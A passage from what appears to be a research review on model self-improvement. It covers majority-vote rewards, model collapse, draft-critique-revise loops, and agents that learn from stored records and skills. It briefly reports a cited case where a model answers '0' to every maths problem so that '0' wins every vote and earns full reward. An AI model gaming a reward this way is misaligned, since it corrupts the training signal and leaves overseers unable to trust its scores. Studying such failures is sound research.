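B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the fraction of them with a wrong majority answer. The errors and the correct gradients have typical sizes s_e and s_g. The alignments ρ_e and ρ_g measure how much the members of each set point in a shared direction, with 0 meaning no shared direction.

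If the errors share no direction (ρ_e = 0), the misdirection shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. If they do share one, it never falls below a floor of

ε (s_e / s_g) √(ρ_e / ρ_g)

For example, suppose 30% of labels are wrong, errors are as large as correct gradients, there is no shrinkage, and ρ_g is 0.02. Wilson and colleagues measured a ρ_g close to this in one model. With 256 problems and unaligned errors, the update points about 13 degrees away from the correct direction. With 2,560 problems, the angle falls to about 4 degrees. But if the errors were as aligned as the correct gradients, the update would still be 17 degrees off even with an infinitely large batch.

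### Testing the theory on real gradients

Wilson and colleagues measured the gradients in five models. They compared the directions of updates using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Even two updates based on correct answers don't match perfectly if they come from different problems, so the researchers split the problems into halves, compared updates across the halves, and corrected for this sampling noise.

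| Model | Correct answers vs correct answers | Votes vs correct answers | Corrected cosine for votes (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

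Sampling error can push an estimated cosine above 1, the maximum for a true cosine. The evidence for a close match is strongest for the smallest Qwen model. The intervals for the Llama models are wider, so some misdirection is possible there. Errors on different problems also looked unaligned. In Qwen3-4B-Base, their average cosine was 0.0004 or less, no more than a random reward would produce.

These comparisons left out problems on which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong, because scoring against the correct answers gives no training signal there. Votes can still give a signal on these problems, but if the model never solves a problem, they can only reward a wrong answer. When the researchers included all 256 problems for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine was still about 0.99, but the misdirection within that batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the correct update.

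Wilson and colleagues ran a more direct test that separated the number of wrong labels from their pattern. They took one set of answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and flipped some of the correct and incorrect labels, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct answers incorrect and the shortest incorrect answers correct.

| Share of scores flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, flips by the length rule |
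| --- | --- | --- |
| about 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| about 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| about 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

If each score flips at random with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the correct one, so a 30% flip rate shrinks it to 40% of its size without changing its direction. When the length rule flips the same share of scores, the update points slightly away from the correct one. This is good evidence that the pattern of errors matters more than their number.

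Wilson and colleagues call the equivalence "local" because it applies to single steps, and small differences can still add up over many steps. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems, once with correct answers and once with votes, and tested both versions on 500 held-out MATH problems after 20 steps.

| Accuracy gain, in percentage points | One attempt | Majority vote of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
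| Trained with votes | 23.7 | 2.6 |
| Trained with correct answers | 26.2 | 9.9 |

Training with votes gave most of the improvement in single attempts but only about a quarter of the improvement in the majority answer. That looks a lot like sharpening, but some of the change goes beyond it. Of the 66 hardest-level problems that the starting model's majority answer got wrong, 13 (20%) had a correct majority answer after training with votes, compared with about 7% from resampling alone. The ceiling in the voting example is therefore not strictly fixed.

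The researchers can't fully explain why the two runs diverged. Doubling the batch didn't clearly help, which suggests that misdirection within single steps isn't the main cause. Errors from successive steps pointed in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.03, and added up a little faster than random errors would. The runs lasted only 26 steps and used one model, from a family that can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness. The theory is therefore much better supported for a single update than for a long loop. The voting run used no answer key, but people supplied the problems, wrote the rule for extracting and comparing answers, and decided when to stop.

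A model's errors are unlikely to cancel out when it has the same misconception about many problems. Training can also stop them from cancelling out. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which a model answers "0" to every maths problem, so "0" wins every vote and earns full reward. Longer experiments with majority-vote rewards have often ended with falling accuracy.

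### Training on unfiltered text

All of these methods select or score the model's outputs before training on them. A loop that does neither risks model collapse, in which repeated training on generated data makes models' outputs resemble the original data less and less. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) traces this mainly to the limited size of each sample. Suppose an unusual expression has a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing in each item of text, and a model generates 1,000 items to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression. A successor that matches this sample exactly will never produce it, so later models trained the same way can't learn it either. Over many rounds, rare outcomes disappear first, and eventually only one outcome remains. Imperfect models and training methods add other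 errors.

Shumailov and colleagues also prove that if each generation fits a normal distribution to samples from the previous one, the distribution's spread shrinks to zero. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) estimates that this takes roughly as many generations as there are samples in each generation, which can be a long time.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They then had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next version on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different coloured tails. The researchers generated text by searching for likely continuations, which probably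 worsened the loss of unusual text. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

Later work supports keeping real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur if each generation of the model trains on the original data and all the data generated so far. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that the final model can still be worse than one trained on real data alone, so avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee improvement. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) recommends using far less generated data than original data.

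Filtering also helps, but the two-answer example shows that the gain depends on the filter. In the simplest case that Shumailov and colleagues analyse, each answer's chance of being the one that survives equals its starting probability. Without a filter, a problem that the model first answers correctly 60% of the time therefore has a 60% chance of ending up always right and a 40% chance of ending up always wrong. Expected average accuracy stays at 0.54, but the model ends up giving only one answer to each problem. Majority voting raises average accuracy to 0.70. An outside checker that accepts only correct answers raises it to 1, because the model already answers every problem correctly some of the time.

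Even a perfect checker has nothing to accept if the model never produces a correct answer. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model learned to write small programs for transforming text, and an interpreter checked every program exactly. The model's scores rose from round to round. But when both models were given enough attempts at each problem, the original outscored the trained one in every run, which suggests that training made rare correct programs more common without adding new ones.

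## Can a model correct its own reasoning without outside feedback?

The simplest way for a model to improve on its usual work would be to draft an answer, criticise it and revise it. The model's weights stay fixed during this process, and the criticism is kept in its context. If this worked reliably, a model could write its own training data for problems that nobody has solved. Early experiments on reasoning mostly failed. Some recent ones have done much better, though they often relied on help not mentioned in their headline claims.

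### Draft, critique, revise

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the procedure its standard form. A single model M writes a first draft y_0 for a problem x, then repeats two steps:

fb_t = M(p_fb, x, y_t)

y_(t+1) = M(p_refine, x, y_0, fb_0, …, y_t, fb_t)

The feedback prompt p_fb and the refinement prompt p_refine contain human-written examples of useful criticism and revision, so the method relies on in-context learning. Earlier drafts and feedback stay in the context to help the model avoid repeating mistakes. The loop runs for at most four rounds. In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. The model comments that a formula would be faster, then revises the program to compute n(n + 1)/2.

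"Self-Refine" reports that when models revised their answers using their own feedback, scores rose by about 20 points on average over seven tasks, including rewriting code and replying in a conversation. Maths scores hardly changed: GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was "everything looks good", although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain in maths rose to more than 5 points, so the models could fix some errors that they had failed to find.

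### With and without the answer key

Other early studies had reported large gains from self-correction in reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found that two of these studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. After each round, the correction loop checked the model's answer against the key and ended if it was right, so the model could fix wrong answers but had no chance to spoil right ones.

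Huang and colleagues ran the procedure both ways, for up to two rounds. The questions in HotpotQA, the third benchmark in the table, require combining several facts.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
| revised, key decides when to stop | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
| revised twice, no key | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
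| revised, key decides when to stop | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |
| revised twice, no key | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |

The GPT-4 figures are rough, since they come from 200 questions per benchmark, or 100 for HotpotQA.

An answer key can raise a model's score even if the model does no reasoning. CommonsenseQA questions have five options. If GPT-3.5 had guessed at random among the remaining options each time the key showed it was wrong, up to two extra guesses per question would have raised its score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it achieved.

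Without the key, the result depends on two rates. If a model starts with accuracy a, repairs a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones, its new accuracy is

a′ = a + (1 − a)r − as

Revision improves accuracy only if r/s is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's initial accuracy, r is the share of wrong answers it repairs, and s is the share of correct answers it spoils. A model that starts at 50% accuracy just has to repair at a higher rate than it spoils, but one that starts at 95% has to repair at more than 19 times the rate it spoils. More accurate models therefore need more reliable judgement to benefit from revision.

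The wording of the request also matters. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to "report any serious problems" lowered its GSM8K score from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round, while asking it to verify the answer and explain lowered it by only half a point. None of the prompts Huang and colleagues tried produced a gain.

They also found a flaw in one of Self-Refine's successes, a task in which the model has to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The requirement to use all of them was clear only in the feedback step. With a clearer first prompt, the first draft covered 82% of the concepts, and refining it reduced coverage to 75%. Having several copies of a model debate one another beat a single answer on GSM8K, but a majority vote over the same number of responses did better (88.2% against 83.0% with nine responses).

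### Ten rounds of rereading

More rounds of revision don't obviously help. In *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025), three small commercial models revised their answers ten times on arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks. Half of the 144 runs used only self-critique, and the other half added one outside check, such as a calculation or a fact, in the third round.

Under self-critique alone, the amount of text that changed per round, measured by edit distance, fell by 55% between the early and late rounds. After the outside check, it rose by 28%. DeVilling interprets this as a process that stalled and that the outside check restarted. But a model that has found the right answer should also stop changing it, and new information in the context should alter the text whether or not the answer improves. Accuracy, a more useful measure, stayed level or fell slightly on arithmetic and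 code under self-critique alone. DeVilling doesn't report whether the outside check raised accuracy, so the study hasn't shown that it restored progress.

### A loop that keeps notes

Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Recursive Thinking*, report much better results with a more elaborate loop. Each round has three steps:

1. The model devises a strategy for each new attempt and writes a solution.
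2. It selects the best solution so far.
3. It compares the other attempts with that one and adds lessons to a list, mostly about what to avoid.

The list goes into the context for the next round. One programming problem was to find the lowest-cost way to turn one string of bits into another. The model's first four rounds failed because its programs never changed bits that were already correct, even though changing them temporarily could lower the total cost. By the fourth round, the model had described this mistake in its notes, and in the fifth it wrote a correct program. Ten independent attempts by the same model had all failed.

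Two open models scored 100% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US school maths competition, using a loop that makes one attempt per round for 64 rounds and takes a majority vote over the attempts. On the 2025 exam, a majority vote over 64 independent attempts scored 96.7% with one model and 93.3% with the other, so the loop gained only one or two problems out of 30. When Zhuang and colleagues repeated the 2025 test, each model missed one problem in one of its three runs.

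The coding results are more informative. Voting doesn't work on programs, so the model writes test cases and a computer runs each candidate program on them. On 203 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 63.5% to 73.9% over eight rounds, and that of o3 rose from 57.1% to 71.9%.

| Accuracy (%) | o4-mini | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
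| One attempt | 63.5 | 57.1 |
| With strategies and notes | 66.5 | 61.6 |
| With strategies, notes and test runs | 73.9 | 71.9 |

Running code is at least partly an outside checker under this report's definition, so Zhuang and colleagues are only partly right to describe this method as improvement without external feedback. Huang and colleagues count running code as external feedback. The computer determines what the program outputs, and the prompt tells the model to include the problem's own examples, whose correct outputs people supplied. But the model decides what most of the tests should expect, so a misunderstanding of the problem can affect both the program and its tests.

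Most of the gain came from these test runs. Without them, o4-mini had found correct solutions to about 78% of the problems by the last round but selected correct ones for only 66.5%. An existing method that repeatedly merges a model's attempts did better than strategies and notes without test runs, scoring 70.4% with o4-mini and 69.7% with o3. Strategies and notes still helped the model find solutions, raising pass@k by 2 to 7 points over the same number of independent attempts.

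### Why the results differ

**Checkable constraints** explain a lot. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models that revised their answers with no tools or answer key. One task was SAT, in which the model looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding them can be very hard, but checking a proposed set is easy. Another was a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. Their counts give the repair and spoiling rates directly:

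| | SAT: wrong answers repaired | SAT: right answers spoiled | HLE: wrong answers repaired | HLE: right answers spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | under 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | under 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 for SAT, 2.5 for HLE) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

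Every model's score rose on both tests, but the HLE gains don't look much like correction. Four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Their scores rose only because they had few right answers to begin with. Mistral Large, for example, started at 9.5%. At the same rates of fixing and spoiling answers, a model that started at 50% would have lost about 27 points. On SAT, the models usually left their right answers alone.

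**Stronger models** aren't reliably better at correcting themselves. In Stav and colleagues' tests, Gemini Pro changed fewer right answers to wrong ones than the other models did, but gained only about a point on HLE. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields from law to maths and graded each answer against a checklist. Over five rounds of unaided revision, the share of answers that met every item changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, went from 29.5% to 31.3%. When it could see the checklist, it reached 75.8%. This supports the idea that models struggle to find what needs fixing, but the checklists were mostly based on reference answers, so they may also have given away part of the solution. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

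Training on self-correction has clearer benefits. Ordinary training in reasoning doesn't seem to be enough. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that once a reasoning model reaches a candidate answer, its later "reflections" mostly confirm it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that their model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They had mathematicians score a set of proofs, trained a verifier to match those scores, and then rewarded the proof-writing model partly for judging its own work as the verifier would. After this training, letting the model revise a proof up to seven times substantially raised its average score on olympiad problems, as graded by the verifier. Human experts judged the proofs from a larger search and found that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical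 Olympiad.

The ability to self-correct came partly from people in this case, since the mathematicians' scores started the process, though automatic labels replaced them in the last two rounds of training. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no human scores. One copy of a model inserts a mistake into a correct chain of thought, and another learns to recover from it. This made small models better at revising their own wrong solutions, but the reward requires knowing the correct final answer.

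Repeated attempts and checks can help even without special training. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that gained less than 2 points on RefineBench. The model wrote a proof, followed detailed instructions to list its errors, reviewed that list and revised the proof. The loop accepted a proof only if it passed five checks, and it could restart from scratch. With web search and code turned off, it solved five of the six IMO problems. The model had earned only 31.6% of the points when it chose the best of 32 attempts. The two methods didn't use equal computing power, but an independent evaluation on a university competition also found a large gain, from 57.7% to 94.5%.

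Repeated checks work well if their mistakes are independent. If one check misses a flaw 40% of the time, five independent checks will all miss it about 1% of the time. But if the model has a blind spot for that kind of flaw, all five may miss it.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra to write, check and revise proofs, with no proof checker or other tools. It scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal cut-off. In a later test on 300 proofs, one version accepted 4.5% of the incorrect proofs when all eight of its checks had to agree. Adding eight checks by a second version reduced this to 1.1%, because the two versions tended to miss different errors. However, the pair also rejected 81% of the correct proofs. That is tolerable in a search that can keep revising, but it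 takes a lot of computing power.

On two of the six competition problems, the system's checks overrated proofs that the official graders gave one point each. A separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also overrated them, so even models from different companies can miss the same errors.

Revision helped more than extra attempts alone. On 30 practice problems worth 210 points, increasing one version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised the score of its top-ranked proofs from 135 to 139. In a similar set-up, up to eight rounds of checking and revision brought that version to 180. Moshkov and colleagues scored these proofs with the same outside jury, so some points may be undeserved.

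### What remains after the problem

In these tests, people still supplied the problems, wrote the instructions for criticising answers, and set the limit on rounds or the standard for accepting a proof. The unaided versions had no answer key or outside checker in the loop. RefineBench also let models decide when to stop, and they typically stopped after three or four rounds, when most answers still failed the checklist.

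Gains from revision last only for the current problem unless an agent saves them in memory or a developer trains a model on them. Even the list of lessons in Test-time Recursive Thinking covers only one problem, and Zhuang and colleagues leave sharing lessons between problems to future work. Moshkov and colleagues trained one version of Nemotron on 67,971 examples of revising a proof, but another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote those examples.

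## Can an agent learn from its own past attempts with its weights frozen?

An agent can carry what it learns from one task to the next without any training, by using its own past attempts as the examples for in-context learning. The cycle has four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task and finds out whether it succeeded.
2. It saves a record of the attempt, or a lesson drawn from it.
3. When it gets a new task, it looks up the most similar records.
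4. It works on the task with those records in its context, then saves the new attempt too.

Developers can let an agent learn from records of its past attempts even if they have no access to the model's weights, and they can later use the same records with a different model.

Much of this work goes back to two systems from 2023. In Reflexion, the model writes a comment on why an attempt failed and reads it before trying again. Reflexion originally used each comment only on the task that prompted it, but later studies also carry the comments over to new tasks. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, builds a library of "skills", which are programs that worked, and reuses them. Unlike some later agents, Voyager does not change the code that runs it.

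### Saving what worked

Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) tested a very simple version of the cycle in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. Their agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on three benchmarks. ALFWorld has household tasks in a text-based world, such as heating an egg and putting it on a table. In InterCode-SQL, the agent writes database queries, and Wordcraft is a game of combining elements to make new ones.

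The agent saved only its successful attempts, because a failed attempt mixes good and bad decisions that are hard to tell apart. At each step of a new task, it retrieved the six most similar attempts (ten for Wordcraft) as examples to follow. After the agent worked through the training tasks, the researchers tested it on separate tasks.

| Success on new tasks (%) | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
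| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few human-written examples | 73 | 75 | 55 |
| Plus all successful attempts | 89 | 79 | 64 |
| Plus selection of whole databases | 91 | 78 | 64 |
| Plus selection of single examples | 90 | 81 | 72 |
| Plus both kinds of selection | 93 | 82 | 69 |
| Human-written examples, success in at least one of five tries | 96 | 82 | 72 |

Identical runs ended with databases of quite different quality, since early successes influence how the agent solves later tasks. To select whole databases, Sarukkai and colleagues grew five in parallel and periodically replaced the worst with a copy of the best. To select single examples, they gave each saved attempt τ a score:

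Q(τ) = Σ o_i f_i(τ) / Σ f_i(τ)

The sums run over the tasks in which the agent retrieved τ. Here f_i(τ) is the number of times the agent retrieved τ during task i, and o_i is 1 if the agent succeeded at that task and 0 if it failed. If the agent retrieved an attempt four times during one successful task, twice during another and twice during a failed one, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. For each training task, the final database keeps only the successful attempt with the highest score. The score measures association, so an attempt that the agent retrieves mostly for hard tasks can score low even if it helps.

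The gains are large for such a simple method. On ALFWorld, saving every success helped about as much as switching to the larger GPT-4o, which scored 88% with the human-written examples. But the gains may be limited, because on every benchmark, five tries without saved attempts did at least as well as one try with the best memory (last row of the table). This looks like sharpening without training, in which memory makes the agent do reliably what it could already do sometimes. A few tasks may still have become solvable for the first time, since the averages can't rule that out.

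Sarukkai and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the saved attempts. The fine-tuned model scored 96% on ALFWorld, 79% on InterCode-SQL and 74% on Wordcraft, so keeping the attempts in memory gave most of the benefit of training on them.

The success signal came from the benchmarks. ALFWorld's software checks, for example, that an egg is hot and on the right table, while InterCode-SQL compares the result of a query with a reference answer. People also supplied the tasks, decided how long the agent practised and wrote between 4 and 18 starting examples per benchmark. Without those examples, the Wordcraft agent still improved, but even after 4,000 training tasks it didn't catch up with the agent that had them.

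### Storing rules instead of records

Full records of past attempts are long and contain many details that matter only once, so many systems have the model distil them into general rules, which take up less of the context. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared the two approaches on ALFWorld, WebShop (finding a product that fits a shopping request) and ScienceWorld (elementary science tasks). Each agent updated its memory over ten rounds of 50 training tasks. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on held-out tasks.

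The table includes ExpeL, an earlier system that extracts rules from past attempts. Wang and colleagues propose the "Temporary rules" method, which saves only records and outcomes. For each task, it either shows the model some records directly or has the model write new rules from them and deletes those rules afterwards.

| Success on held-out tasks (%) | No memory | Records | Stored rules | Records and stored rules | ExpeL | Temporary rules |
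| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 7.2 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 38.0 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 88.0 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 32.8 | 52.6 |
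| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 38.6 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 51.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 45.0 | 59.9 |

Memory usually helped, despite the paper's title. The researchers tested seven memory methods, including two not shown here, in nine settings, and only five of the 63 results were worse than having no memory. Some of those five drops are small enough to be noise. The clearest failure is ExpeL with Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, where the success rate fell from 29.3% to 7.2%.

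Records beat stored rules in seven of the nine settings. In a more controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues tested two versions of their method that differed only in whether the agent deleted its rules after each task or kept them for later. Keeping them lowered Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on these tasks, lost 3 points on ALFWorld and 7 on WebShop.

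### How a wrong rule can come back

One possible reason is that a mistaken rule affects the records the agent later learns from. The following example is invented, but ALFWorld does require an agent to be holding an object to heat it.

**Storage.** The agent has to heat a potato and put it on the dining table. It first puts the potato there cold, then picks it up, heats it and brings it back. The agent saves the attempt because it succeeded, and the model then summarises it in a rule that repeats the mistake: "Put the food on the table before heating it."

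**Use.** The next task is to heat an egg and put it on the table. The agent retrieves the rule and follows it.

```
Without the rule (6 steps):
  go to counter, take egg, go to microwave, heat egg,
  go to table, put egg down

With the rule (12 steps):
  go to counter, take egg, go to table, put egg down,
  go to microwave, heat egg (nothing happens), go to table,
  take egg, go to microwave, heat egg, go to table, put egg down
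```

This attempt also succeeds, so the agent saves it too. If a developer then notices the wasted steps and deletes the rule, the records of both attempts remain. When the model next compares the successful attempts, it finds that the agent put the food on the table first both times, so it writes the same rule again.

The success signal can't reveal this mistake, because each task ended with hot food on the table. The detour causes failure only when the agent runs out of steps, perhaps in a kitchen where the egg is hard to find. Keeping only records doesn't fully solve the problem, since an agent can copy the detour from a record.

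Wang and colleagues call this process error reproduction. They write the chance that one round of summarising brings back a faulty rule in this way as

q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the model summarises records from attempts made with a faulty rule in the context. If it does, α is the chance that the new rule is also faulty, and η is the chance that the system then stores that faulty rule. Say these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. A faulty rule then has an 18% chance of returning in each round, and an 86% chance of returning at least once in ten rounds if the chance per round stays the same and rounds are independent. Deleting the original rule does not by itself lower q, α or η. Deleting the affected records lowers q, and checking new rules before storing them lowers η.

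The evidence that faulty rules lead to more faulty rules in practice is weak. Wang and colleagues labelled a rule faulty if agents did at least 5 points worse on the test tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings, rules descended from faulty ones were more likely to be faulty, by up to 55 points. But an agent may retrieve a rule and its descendants mainly on hard tasks, which would make them all look faulty. The researchers also don't report how many rules were in each group.

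In another of their tests, wrong rules did little immediate harm. GPT-5.5 wrote useful and deliberately wrong versions of the same skills for AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. On 30 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without skills, 40% with the useful ones and 20% with the wrong ones. The 3-point drop with wrong skills is about one task. So storing rules clearly hurt in the controlled comparison, but the reason is less clear. The agent may often have reused rules on tasks they didn't fit, even though they were right for the tasks they came from.

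### Testing a lesson before storing it

A lesson like "look in the fridge first" can help an agent find an egg but waste time if the next task is to find a mug. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a lesson after each task, then measured how the lesson changed its performance on other tasks. Many lessons helped on tasks that needed the same approach and did harm on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons did more harm than ones that stated when they applied, and adding such a condition often removed much of the harm while keeping the benefit.

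They then built a system that treats each lesson as a hypothesis. The agent must state when the lesson applies, what to do differently, what should happen as a result and how to check it. The system adds the lesson temporarily and, by default, runs three sets of tests:

- On 8 tasks where the lesson should help, it must raise the average score by at least 3 points.
- On 16 tasks chosen to make it misfire, it may fail at most 5% of the time.
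- On 16 tasks that the agent could already solve, it may lower the average score by at most 1 point.

If a lesson helps but misfires in a recognisable kind of situation, the system narrows its condition once and tests it again.

In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. Among those it rejected, 101 had helped with similar tasks. These failed 23% of the tests designed to make them misfire, while the stored lessons failed about 1%. An agent that kept every lesson that helped would therefore have stored nearly as many bad lessons as good ones.

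Removing the misfire tests raised the share of stored lessons that later did harm from 3.6% to 10.6%, and lowered success on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, from 39.8% to 37.4%. When a language model's judgement replaced the automatic checks, 9.4% of stored lessons did harm and WebArena success fell to 36.7%. The method therefore depends on an outside checker, which people have to build for each kind of task.

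A model's judgement may still be better than no check. On WebShop, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen new rules before they were stored, which raised the success rate of the agent using the stored rules from 38.7% to 46.0%.

Even automatic tests miss some bad lessons. A lesson that fails on one in ten similar tasks has a 19% chance of passing 16 randomly chosen tests. Tang and colleagues choose tests that are more likely to expose a flaw, and their system also monitors stored lessons and stops using those that repeatedly fail.

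### Why stored skills help

Some developers now store lessons as "skills", short documents that explain how to do a kind of task, what to check and what to avoid. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model write skills from sets of five earlier attempts and varied how many of the five had succeeded. They tested OpenAI's Codex agent and Google's Gemini CLI agent on three benchmarks, two of which consist of command-line tasks.

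| Success rate (%) | No memory | Skill from five successes | Skill from five failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4 | 75.5 | 51.6 |
| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8 | 72.5 | 45.0 |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 53.9 | 74.5 | 43.0 |
| Gemini, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0 | 79.2 | 47.7 |
| Gemini, SkillsBench | 47.6 | 74.3 | 41.0 |
| Gemini, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 56.2 | 66.9 | 46.2 |

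Skills based on successes helped in every case, and skills based only on failures always made the agent perform worse than it did with no memory. The model writing the skill also needed to be told which attempts had succeeded. With three successes and two failures, Gemini scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 if that model could see the outcomes and 40.0% if it couldn't. Taking notes could therefore make an agent perform worse if it has to guess whether it succeeded. The gains may not be as large on new tasks, because the researchers seem to have tested each skill on the same task it came from.

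To find out why skills help, Jiang and colleagues had a language model compare 528 sets of runs. Each set covered one task, attempted without memory, with cleaned-up records and with a skill. In 65.7% of cases, the skill's main contribution was a workable procedure, such as which steps to take in what order. It supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5%. Failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs without memory to 0.2% with skills, but errors in the logic of a solution fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%. This fits the idea that memory mostly saves an agent from rediscovering what it can already do. In 10.0% of the runs with a skill, the agent misapplied or ignored the skill's guidance.

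Skills also beat cleaned-up records by 6 points in these comparisons, whereas Wang and colleagues found that records usually beat stored rules. Two differences help reconcile these results. Command-line records are long, and agents given them ran out of time in 10.6% of runs, compared with 1.7% without memory. The skills were also written for the current task, like the temporary rules that did best in Wang and colleagues' study. Summaries seem to work well when they are newly written and fit the task, but badly when an agent accumulates them and applies them to other tasks.

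### Do the gains keep growing?

The gains from learning from past attempts level off in the experiments with the clearest data. On ALFWorld, the agent built by Sarukkai and colleagues went from 73% to 84% after 100 training tasks, but the next 3,400 tasks added only 5 points. The model sees only a few examples at a time, so the agent retrieves each new example less often as its database of past attempts grows. *Mem²Evolve* (2026) also reports that a fairly small initial memory gives most of the gain, with diminishing returns after that.

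More experience can make an agent worse. According to *Hippo* (2026), an agent that keeps adding experience without consolidating it can lose its early gains and end up performing worse than it would without memory. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Llama-4-Scout's success with both records and stored rules also declined in the later rounds, most clearly on ScienceWorld.

A growing skill library can also give a false impression of progress. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, examined an agent that had accepted a new skill because the agent's average score rose by 0.006, not much more than the margin of error. When they removed one skill at a time, they found that the new skill contributed nothing measurable, while an older one added 0.084 to the score. On a different benchmark, the older skill seemed to lower the score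 slightly, though this could be chance.

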